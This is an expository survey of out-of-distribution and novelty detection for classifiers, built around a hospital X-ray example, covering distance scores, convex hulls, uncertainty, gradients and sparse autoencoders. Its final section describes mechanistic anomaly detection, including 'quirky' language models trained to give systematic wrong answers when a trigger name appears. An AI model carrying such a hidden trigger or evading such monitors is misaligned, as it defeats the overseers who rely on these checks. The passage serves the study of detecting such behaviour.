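Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbours*, measure a test image's novelty by its distance to the k-th nearest training image. They pass each training and test image through the network, take the vector from the penultimate layer, and divide it by its length so that only its direction matters. The novelty score is the k-th smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the test vector and the training vectors. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. They set the threshold to accept a chosen share of familiar images, such as 95%, which requires no novel images.

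*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the reference set alone. It computes the distance from each reference point to its k-th nearest neighbour. With 1,000 reference points and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these distances. However, if the reference points are also the network's training examples, the network may pack them together more tightly than new familiar inputs, and the rule would then flag more than 5% of those inputs as novel.

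### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although familiar data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a point x, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, it is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

If the features are uncorrelated, we calculate the Mahalanobis distance by dividing each feature's squared difference from the centre by that feature's variance, adding the results and taking the square root. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), the first feature has variance 100 and the second has variance 1.

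| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | √(100/100) = 1 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | √(16/1) = 4 |

The point (10, 0) is further from the centre than (0, 4) by Euclidean distance but nearer by Mahalanobis distance. It is one standard deviation from the centre, which is quite ordinary, whereas (0, 4) is four standard deviations away.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre in Euclidean terms, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point is farther because familiar inputs that are high on one feature are nearly always high on the other. Changing a feature's units doesn't change the distance, since the covariance matrix changes with them.

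Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply this distance to network features. They compute the average feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then score an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the closest class average. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution with that covariance, a larger distance means a lower probability density, so the method is a low-probability test in feature space.

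They tested it with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as the novel images, the same pair of data sets on which density models of pixels had failed. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax baseline detected 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96%. The first alters each image very slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class before scoring it. The second combines distances from several layers of the network. Early layers often separated novel images better than the last layer, probably because they keep more detail about the input.

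Sun and colleagues object that features need not be normally distributed, and a statistical test rejected normality for their own network's features. They compared the two scores on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR@95, the share of novel images wrongly accepted.

| Novel images | Mahalanobis | 50th nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
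| Scenes (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average over five data sets | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The nearest-neighbour score does better on average, but Mahalanobis distance does much better on house numbers. An engineer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like can't tell from these results which score to use.

Changing the network's training made more difference than changing the score. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour score's average FPR@95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1%. The training images and the rule did not change. The detector still accepted 39% of images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset.

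### Outside the convex hull

All these scores need a threshold. Under a geometric definition that doesn't need one, an input is novel if it lies outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

With training points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside, because it is half the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) is outside, because its coordinates add up to 6 and no average of the training points can have coordinates that add up to more than 4. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that linear programming can efficiently check whether a point is inside the hull.

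Predicting inside the hull is often called interpolation, and predicting outside it extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses these definitions and argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

The 1,000-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section shows why. A new sample lies about 31.6 from the origin. If each training point is projected onto the line from the origin through this sample, the positions along the line follow a standard normal distribution, so the largest among a million training points is only about 5. No weighted average of the training points can lie further along the line than the furthest of them, so the new sample, at 31.6, is far outside the hull. The training set would need roughly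 10^219 points for even one to lie that far along the line.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. Under this theorem, the training set must have more than about 2^(d/2)/d points for a new point to fall inside the training set's convex hull. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, but at d = 100 the formula gives about 11 trillion points.

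They found the same pattern in real images. They randomly selected some of the 512 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Features kept | MNIST digits | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

All of these test images are familiar, since they come from the same data sets as the training images. With 30 features, a detector based on the hull would still flag nearly all the CIFAR and ImageNet images as novel. If familiar and novel images both lie outside the hull, the criterion can't separate them.

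Balestriero and colleagues argue that, because models do well on test images outside the hull, being outside it does not indicate that a model will fail, and that researchers need better geometric definitions. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) also holds that an input outside the hull is not necessarily out-of-distribution, but reports evidence that models make more mistakes there.

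An engineer could refine the criterion by using an input's distance outside the hull as a novelty score, but would then need a threshold again. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull of the training images, though not very far outside. However, according to *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021), a test image has to change significantly to reach the hull, in ways that affect the object it shows.

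### Does a lower-dimensional representation help?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that images and network features only appear to be high-dimensional. They may vary in just a few underlying ways, so a representation with one number for each way would have few dimensions.

Whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points can depend on how the points are represented, even when the representations contain the same information. Suppose the training points are at 0° and 90° on a circle of radius 1, and a new point is at 45°. If each point is represented by its angle, the new point is inside the hull because 45 lies between 0 and 90. If each is represented by its two coordinates, the hull is the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new point, (0.71, 0.71), lies outside it.

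Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined a layer of 128 numbers. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to reconstruct the original 128 well enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these smaller spaces, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

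Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. Their simulated data lay along a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and new points still fell outside the hull. They found that whether new points fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. The two results are compatible because an autoencoder can straighten a curve, just as describing points on the circle by their angle straightens the circle. Researchers also disagree about how much a feature space must be reduced, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images still requires significant extrapolation with 64 features.

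A more serious problem is that reducing the dimension can put points inside the hull that were outside it before. Balestriero and colleagues took the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. They mapped the corners to two dimensions with eight popular methods, and many corners wrongly appeared to lie between others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his autoencoder kept the information the classifier needs, but a novel input may differ in something the autoencoder discarded. He tested only familiar images, so his results show that a hull in few dimensions causes fewer false alarms, but not whether it detects novel inputs.

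Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the hull is the wrong criterion. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare them with the half outside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the classifier's accuracy more reliably than hull membership did. The classifier was likely to label an image correctly if it was close to a training image, even outside the hull, and was more likely to mislabel images inside the hull that were far from every training image. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* points out that a hull can contain large regions with no training data, which is why an image inside it can be far from every training image.

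### Outside the support

A less demanding criterion replaces the hull with the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs the source can produce. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, call a test distribution out-of-support if it sometimes produces inputs from a region where the training distribution has zero probability. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, requires that the training and test supports not overlap. Under either definition, new samples from the same source stay within the support, however many dimensions they have.

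But the criterion can be too lenient. The brightness of the old scanner's images followed a normal distribution, which gives every range of values some probability. No brightness is outside its support, so even a scan 50 standard deviations brighter than average would count as familiar.

The engineer also has only a finite set of scans, which does not show everywhere a sample could fall. One way to estimate the support is to draw a ball of radius r around each training point and count everything inside any ball as supported. An input is outside the estimated support exactly when its nearest training point is more than r away. This is the nearest-neighbour rule again, with r as the threshold.

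Support does help define new combinations of familiar parts, such as the cartoon elephant in the earlier example. Netanyahu and colleagues call an input out-of-combination if each of its parts is within the support of the training data but the parts need not occur together there. They also show that describing an out-of-support input differently can sometimes turn it into a new combination.

Suppose the training inputs are numbers from 0 to 10 and the new input is 12. It is outside the training support, but we can write it as 10 + 2. The number 10 occurs in training, and 2 is a familiar difference, such as the one between 3 and 5, so only the combination is new. If the training data cover enough combinations and the correct answers depend on the two parts in a suitably simple way, a model with a low enough training error is guaranteed to have a bounded error on such inputs. The representation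 therefore determines whether 12 counts as a new number or a new combination of familiar ones.

### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues examined how much of a distance score's error comes from the features. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and took novel images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of textures, and a collection of plants and animals.

Li and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of novel ones, using labels that no real detector would have. Even with these labels, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on unseen images from the harder collections. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but a detector that has seen no novel images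 is unlikely to find them.

A simpler experiment shows how the overlap arises. A network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from images of the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. It could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur, ears or four legs, and nothing in its training rewarded it for learning how cats differ from dogs.

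Even when novel and familiar images differ in some features, a distance computed over all features can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar images. Novel images differ only in the first feature, whose mean is 3. Distance from the familiar mean on that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. If we use all 512 features, the squared distance of a familiar image averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and novelty adds only 9 on average. The AUROC falls to about 0.58.

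To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues found the directions in feature space along which a combined set of familiar and novel images varies most. They kept between 32 and 256 of these directions, whichever number gave the best result, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

The hospital could not use this method, because finding the directions requires the novel images. The directions also don't carry over from one kind of novelty to another. In one network, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of textures and of plants and animals significantly worse. On the two vision transformers (a common design of image network), detectors that try to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, including ViM, did little or no better than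 plain Mahalanobis distance.

Larger networks with more varied training learn more features, which slowly reduces the overlap. But Li and colleagues still attribute an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD to indistinguishable features in the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet.

A distance score can therefore detect only differences that the representation keeps, and it also counts differences that don't matter to the user. Long and colleagues' measure of semantic shift deals with the second problem by leaving out appearance, which they had already decided was irrelevant.

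### The X-ray cases

Suppose the hospital measures distance in the feature space of its own classifier, and the classifier has learned to ignore contrast and grain. The new scanner's image of pneumonia will then lie close to the old scanner's images and count as familiar. It would probably count as novel if the hospital measured distance between pixels, or between features from an early layer. A hospital that wants to detect images from new scanners, but also wants its classifier to ignore differences between scanners, may need a separate representation for each purpose.

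The unknown disease poses the same problem as the dogs. If it casts a shadow like that of pneumonia, and the features that distinguish the two didn't help separate the known conditions, the classifier may never have learned those features. If so, the scan will lie among the pneumonia scans, and neither Mahalanobis distance nor any choice of k will reveal that it is new. Features from a network trained on a wider range of lung diseases would give the hospital a better chance of detecting it.

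The cat photograph will probably be far from every scan, particularly if the features come from a network that was also trained on everyday photographs. This is less certain if the network was trained only on X-rays, because its training did not require it to represent fur or whiskers, and it may respond to a few edges in the photograph as it would to ribs.

For the rare condition, the result can depend on k. Suppose a new scan of it lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 from the three training scans of the same condition and at least 0.9 from all the others, and the threshold is 0.6. The scan is familiar if k is 3 or less and novel if k is 4 or more, so it would be novel with the 50 neighbours that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Under the class-centre rule, the scan would be familiar if it lay close to the average of the three training scans, although an average of so few scans is only a rough estimate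 of the class's true centre.

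## Measuring novelty by the model's own response

Density and distance scores compare an input with the training data. The hospital could instead measure how its classifier responds to each scan. A scan might count as novel if the classifier's diagnosis is uncertain, if training on the scan would change the classifier a lot, or if the classifier computes its diagnosis in an unusual way.

### Confidence and entropy

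The last layer of a classifier computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, the softmax baseline of earlier sections. A lower value indicates a more novel input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in that paper, and the baseline was still not easy to beat five years later.

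The probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. With two labels, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the higher one a probability of 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, so a moderate gap looks like near certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. This probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier usually gave real digits a higher top probability than noise.

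Their other results varied a good deal with the choice of novel inputs.

| Familiar inputs | Novel inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.85 |
| Messages on 15 newsgroup subjects | Messages on 5 other subjects | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 0.61 |

The last two rows come from a model that labels each word's part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel say the figure for blogs is low because blogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are.

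The maximum probability ignores how the rest of the probability is spread over the other labels. Predictive entropy takes all the labels into account:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Entropy is 0 bits when one label has all the probability, and it is highest when every label has the same probability. Entropy and maximum probability can rank inputs differently. With four labels, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) have an entropy of 1 bit, and (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) have an entropy of 1.71 bits. The second input is more novel by entropy, but the first is more novel by maximum probability. In practice the difference seems to be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and its results were close to those of maximum probability.

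### Disagreement between networks

A classifier can be unsure about a scan for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity that more training scans would not remove, as when two conditions cast the same shadow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having trained on too few scans of that kind, so more of them would reduce it. This second kind seems closer to what people mean by novelty.

One set of probabilities can't distinguish the two, since an answer of (0.5, 0.5) fits either. Engineers therefore often train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, which gives them a deep ensemble. Where the data settle the answer, the networks should agree, and where the data leave it open, they may not. The entropy of their average answer then splits into two parts:

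entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + mutual information

The first term on the right measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has two networks that classify inputs into two labels.

| Answers of the two networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
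| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The average answer is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so neither its entropy nor its maximum probability tells them apart. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. Learning which network was right would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits in the first row and leave it at 1 bit in the second.

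### Is doubt about the label doubt about the source?

Softmax probabilities are spread over the known labels and always add up to 1, so they cannot represent the possibility that none of the labels fits. Li and colleagues argue that methods based on uncertainty therefore measure doubt about which known label is correct, when a detector needs to measure doubt about whether the input comes from the familiar source. Either kind of doubt can be high while the other is low.

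Some familiar images are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several things with their own labels, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Li and colleagues identified such photographs using human annotations and found that networks made significantly less certain predictions about them than about other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating these familiar photographs from the novel images in ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

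A network can label novel images wrongly and still be confident. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled them as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were often just as confident about pictures of striped textures, and scores based on uncertainty separated these from familiar photographs about as well as guessing.

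Li and colleagues found the same problem with images other than stripes. They tested 14 networks on three collections of novel images. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for entropy and for two scores computed from the raw logits. Larger networks did better but still performed poorly. On ImageNet-OOD, the baseline accepted 83% of novel images with a small network and 56% with the largest one.

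They report a similar failure with text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. All four scores had an FPR@95 of at least 95% on these pairs, which is no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than the dog example because the model has the same three-way task as in training, so its confident answers may well be correct. A user who wants to detect new categories or probable errors would not necessarily want a warning about these pairs.

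Using only the epistemic part of the uncertainty should help with the photographs of desks and keyboards, because well-trained networks can agree that two labels are equally good. But Li and colleagues object to epistemic uncertainty too. As familiar data accumulate, the range of parameter values that fit them narrows. With unlimited data only one setting would be left, so every network in the ensemble would give the same answer and the mutual information would be zero for every input. That would include dogs, even though the training set contained only cars and trucks, so epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input comes from a new source.

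To illustrate this, they trained a single layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a fixed network, and estimated which parameter values were plausible given the data. As the training set grew, the range of plausible values shrank and detection of novel images got worse, until it was about as good as detection with one ordinary classifier. It is odd for a measure of novelty to become less useful as the model learns more about what is familiar.

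### What the model has yet to learn

Some researchers defend epistemic uncertainty, and many use novelty detection to test how well a method estimates it. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, justifies this test on the grounds that epistemic uncertainty should reflect a lack of knowledge, and an input from a distribution the model was not trained on is "the prototypical case of ignorance."

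Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define the quantity in a way that suggests the best reply to Li and colleagues. Let θ̄ be the ensemble's average answer and θ the true probabilities of the labels for the input. Epistemic uncertainty is

expected loss when predicting θ̄ − expected loss when predicting θ

where the expectation runs over everything the ensemble considers a possible θ. It is how much the model can expect to gain by learning the truth about this input. If the loss is the logarithmic one normally used in training, the formula gives the mutual information.

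On this definition, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, because the model has less left to learn. It does not identify where the input came from. A hospital deciding whether to label more scans of some kind may care more about what the classifier would learn from them than about which machine produced them.

The choice of loss also changes what counts as something to learn. If two networks give two labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), they have 0.09 bits of epistemic uncertainty under the logarithmic loss. They have none under zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top label is right, because both favour the first label. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information, the log-loss version, did best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while the zero-one version did best at choosing which examples to label next.

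*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also reports that mutual information is better suited to detecting novelty than to detecting errors. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the mutual information of a deep ensemble was on average 3.2 times higher for the novel images. Maximum softmax probability was better than mutual information at identifying the model's errors on familiar images, because errors come from ambiguous images as well as from missing knowledge. A ratio of averages doesn't show how much the values for the two groups overlap, so mutual information could be either a good or a mediocre detector of the novel images.

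The argument from unlimited data also has a gap, because familiar data can leave some parameters undetermined. Suppose a classifier's logit for pneumonia is ax₁ + bx₂, its logit for "healthy" is 0, and x₂ is zero in every training scan. Then no number of training scans will determine b. If a new scan has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, a network with b = 0.55 gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, and a network with b = −0.55 gives it 10%. These networks disagree as much as those in the first row of the table above, however large the training set. But if x₂ varies even slightly among the training scans, enough scans will determine b and the disagreement will vanish.

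Real networks appear to lose much of their disagreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline regions of an image, found that epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than aleatoric uncertainty in nearly all the models it tested. It cites earlier work in which the problem gets worse as networks get larger. The problem was less severe in ensembles, which were also the best at detecting out-of-distribution images.

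A more serious weakness of the reply is that the formula gives the expected gain according to the model's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Every possible θ is a set of probabilities for the known labels only. If every network in the ensemble classifies the new disease as pneumonia with 99% confidence, the mutual information is zero, even though the disease is missing from the training data and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) counts incomplete training data among the causes of epistemic uncertainty. As with the Bayesian learner whose hypotheses about a coin were all wrong, there is much to learn, but none of the ensemble's hypotheses represents it.

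A score of this kind also doesn't show which labels the model is uncertain about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes two errors by a model that grades the severity of a disease. The model gave one patient with grade 3 disease a grade of 0 and another a grade of 2. The first error is far more dangerous, but its mutual information was 0.024, compared with 0.027 for the second. The paper splits the total into a contribution from each label, which did distinguish the two errors. It also warns that no such score reliably detects out-of-distribution inputs in all settings.

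### How much an input would change the model

If an input is novel when the model has something to learn from it, an engineer could measure novelty by how much the model would change if it trained on that input. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which is how fast the error would rise or fall as that parameter changed. A large gradient means that training on the input would change the model a lot.

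The size of the gradient depends on more than the size of the error. Suppose a model multiplies an internal signal a by a parameter w to make its prediction, and the error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the correct value. If the prediction is off by 2, the gradient for w has size 2 × 2 × a, which is 4 when a is 1 and 0.4 when a is 0.1. The same error therefore produces a much larger gradient when the input strongly activates the part of the model that contains w.

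Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, used gradients to detect novel images. Computing a gradient requires a correct answer, which nobody has for a new image. They therefore used an autoencoder, whose correct output is its input. They trained one on images of a single class, such as the digit 5, then measured the gradient of its reconstruction error for images of other digits. The size of the gradient separated fives from other digits better than the reconstruction error did.

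The main tests used the direction of the gradient as well as its size. A small classifier was trained on the gradients of familiar images and of the same images with noise added, then tested on other classes. The same procedure was repeated with the reconstruction error and with the latent loss, which measures how unusual the compressed version of an image is. Each class took a turn as the familiar one, and the table gives the average AUROC.

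| Data | Reconstruction error | Latent loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.230 | 0.718 | 0.953 |
| Clothing | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.542 | 0.562 | 0.582 |

Gradients did best on all three data sets, but on photographs they were not much better than guessing. On traffic signs altered by rain, haze, dirt or blur, they reached an average of 0.746. The comparison also depends on using noisy images to stand in for novelty. Reconstruction error did far worse than chance on digits, and Kwon and colleagues suspect this is partly due to that choice. Some of the gradients' advantage may therefore come from how well a classifier trained on noise transfers to new classes, rather than from the size of the update.

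A large update doesn't always mean that the model has learned something, either. Random static produces a large error, but an autoencoder that adjusted its parameters to one image of static would be no better at reconstructing the next. A gradient-based novelty score could therefore stay high for static no matter how many such images the hospital had already received.

### Bayesian surprise

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a measure that deals with static. Bayesian surprise is the amount by which data D change an observer's beliefs about a set of hypotheses. If P(h) is the observer's belief in hypothesis h beforehand and P(h|D) the belief afterwards, the surprise is

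S(D) = the sum over all h of P(h|D) log₂ [P(h|D) / P(h)]

This is the relative entropy from an earlier section, applied to beliefs instead of coin tosses. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same.

Suppose an engineer believes there is a 1% chance that the scanner's detector is broken, and that only a broken detector produces static. The first image of static raises this belief to 100%, so the surprise is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. The second image doesn't change the belief, so its surprise is zero. But if each image has 100 pixels that are black or white at random, every later image is one of 2^100 equally likely patterns, and a score based on low probability, −log₂ p, would stay at 100 bits.

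Bayesian surprise also shows what mutual information has to do with learning. Take the two networks that answered (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and give each a belief of 0.5. If a doctor reveals that the first label is correct, the belief in the first network rises to 0.9 and the belief in the second falls to 0.1. The surprise is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

The second label would give the same result, so the expected surprise is 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information in the table. When both networks output (0.5, 0.5), neither label would change the beliefs, so the expected surprise is zero. In general, the mutual information is the Bayesian surprise from learning the label, averaged over the model's predictions for that label. The hospital can compute the mutual information when the scan arrives, but it needs the diagnosis to compute the actual surprise.

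The measure shares a weakness with mutual information, because the beliefs it tracks cover only the listed hypotheses. If a scan has a probability of 10^−30 under every hypothesis, the beliefs don't change and the surprise is zero, even though the scan fits none of them. Itti and Baldi tested their measure against where people look when they watch videos. The test gives some evidence that the measure matches human attention, but it doesn't show how well the measure detects inputs that are novel to a classifier.

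### Unusual internal features

The measures so far use a model's answers or its errors. Another option is to look at the internal vectors that the model computes on the way to an answer. A feature distance does this by treating the whole vector as a point in space. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the vector into parts. It encodes an internal vector x as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, then reconstructs x from the list as Dz, where D is a matrix. During training it minimises

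‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few non-zero numbers. Researchers call each position in z a feature, and hope that many of them correspond to concepts a person could recognise.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied this method to novelty in *At the Edge of Understanding*. With most language models, nobody can be sure what is missing from the training text, so they trained a small one on children's stories that another model had generated. These stories should contain no typos, which made typos almost certainly new to the model. Because the model read text one letter at a time, a typo could not change how the text was divided into symbols. They then put typos into a growing share of the words in 50 new stories, and the number of features that each story activated rose almost in proportion. When every word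 had a typo, the stories activated nearly 30% more features in the sixth layer than clean text did.

They combine two signals in a score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + the sum over all features of z_i log[(1 − p_i)/p_i]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and p_i is the share of the training text on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of the training text adds log 99, or 4.6, for each unit of its strength. A feature active on half the text adds nothing, and one active on 90% subtracts 2.2. An input scores high if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, if it activates rare features, or both.

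The table compares this score with two older ones at separating clean stories from stories with typos.

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The autoencoder score does slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, and both do much better than entropy. The autoencoder score is also higher for text in a different style, averaging 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare.

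The model learned more from text with high scores. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with typos into ten groups by score, trained the model further on one group at a time, and tested it on other stories with typos. Training on the highest-scoring tenth left its final loss 2.9% lower than training on the lowest-scoring tenth. The difference was 1.6% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% when they sorted by entropy. The effect is small, but in this test the score was a better guide than entropy to what the model had yet to learn.

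The score has limits as a definition of novelty. The typos, the poetry and the Shakespeare are all less regular than simple children's stories, so the results don't show how the score would treat novel text that is more regular, such as one letter repeated for a page. Density models of images failed on that kind of novelty. The score also doesn't distinguish a typo from an old-fashioned verb, so it doesn't show what has changed.

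The last limit is that the reference values, p_i and s, come from the autoencoder's training text, which may differ from the language model's. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, using an autoencoder trained on chat conversations. Typos in 80% of the words raised the average score from 772 to 859, although the researchers note that this model's training data probably contained many typos. A high score therefore doesn't show that the language model's training data lacked such text.

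### The same answer for a different reason

A model can reach an ordinary answer in an unusual way, even when the input looks ordinary. Suppose the hospital's portable scanner prints a small marker on each image, and staff use it mainly for very sick patients. The classifier may have learned to answer "pneumonia" when it detects the marker. On most scans its answer depends on a shadow in the lung, but on a portable scan of healthy lungs it depends on the marker.

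Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch such cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to Paul Christiano, who proposed it in 2022, and describes it as flagging actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons. The reasons don't have to be identified. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the problem more formally. A defender has a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms at work on the trusted set or from different ones. The reference is therefore the trusted set, even if the model was trained on far more data.

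The same paper measures the similarity of mechanisms with influence functions, which estimate how much the model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters. A simplified version compares gradients. Suppose one parameter governs the response to shadows and another the response to markers. The gradient on a trusted scan might be (1, 0), since only the shadow parameter matters there. A scan with gradient (0.9, 0.1) depends on nearly the same mechanism, while a scan with gradient (0, 1) depends on a different one. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same size, so the measure of update size would not distinguish those two scans.

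Researchers have tested detectors on "quirky" language models, which they train to answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses only Alice's easy questions as the trusted set. At each layer, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the internal vector) estimates the odds that a statement is true. The detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the odds from all layers and those of the trusted examples. It is then tested on separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. A detector that responded only to difficulty would flag both groups equally and get an AUROC of 0.5, so a higher score indicates that the detector responds to something besides difficulty.

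*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) runs similar tests with a wider range of internal signals. In its online setting, the detector learns only from trusted examples, as it would if it had to judge each input on arrival. In its offline setting, it can also use the unlabelled test examples. Because Alice's and Bob's prompts contain different names, a detector could succeed in either setting by registering the name, without picking up any difference in how the model reaches its answer.

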